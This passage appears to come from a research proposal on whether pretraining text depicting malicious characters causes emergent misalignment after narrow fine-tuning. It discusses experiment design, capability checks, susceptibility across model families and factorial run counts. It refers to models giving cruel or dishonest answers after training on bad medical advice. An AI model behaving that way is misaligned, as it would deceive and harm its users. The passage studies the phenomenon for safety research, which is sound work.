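A twin experiment that used only the eight questions could therefore miss the effect of the content. Removing malicious characters from the data might leave the overall rate of misaligned answers unchanged while making those answers less cruel and more dishonest. Researchers who measured eight behaviours, however, would have to choose the main one in advance or correct for testing several.

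The benchmark also measures knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and flags any model that loses more than 5 percentage points while becoming more misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible model, lost 6.67 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability. The same check would show whether filtering had just made the twin less capable.

### What "language models generally" would require

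A clear result from this experiment would apply only to one behaviour in one kind of small model, probably trained on English. Biderman and colleagues criticise drawing conclusions about language models as a whole from models whose training text is at least 90 per cent English. To test whether a representation formed in one language affects behaviour in another, researchers could remove malicious characters only from the English text, then fine-tune and test the models in a different language.

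Susceptibility also differs greatly between model families. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, average susceptibility ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The near-zero result may come from the fine-tuning method, which in 48 of that model's 64 layers did not change the parts that carry information between positions in the text. Researchers would need to try another method before taking such a result as evidence about pretraining. They would also need several harmful datasets, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that the questions that drew the worst answers differed between fine-tuning datasets, even when the starting model was the same.

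The number of settings needed depends on the claim. One successful experiment would show that pretraining content can cause unexpected behaviour in this way, and one clear failure would refute the claim that it always does. To claim that it usually does, researchers need a sample of settings that vary in model family, model size, language and behaviour. If the effect appeared in all 10 of 10 randomly chosen settings, up to 26 per cent of all settings could still lack it, at 95 per cent confidence. If it appeared in all 20 of 20, that limit would fall to 14 per cent.

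A larger factorial design could test several behaviours without multiplying the number of runs. Suppose researchers suspect four kinds of pretraining content of causing such behaviours: malicious characters, nineteenth-century writing, texts about Germany between the wars, and partisan writing about Israel. Each of 24 pretraining runs would include some, all or none of them, with each kind present in 12 runs. Four separate experiments of the same precision would need 96 runs. The saving depends on each kind of content having little influence on the effects of the others.

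Each kind of content would also serve as unrelated text for the other three. Removing malicious characters should limit the spread of misalignment from training on bad medical advice, but training on old bird names should still make the model behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Removing nineteenth-century writing should weaken the bird-name effect and leave the spread of misalignment intact. A general loss of quality from filtering would be unlikely to produce both results.
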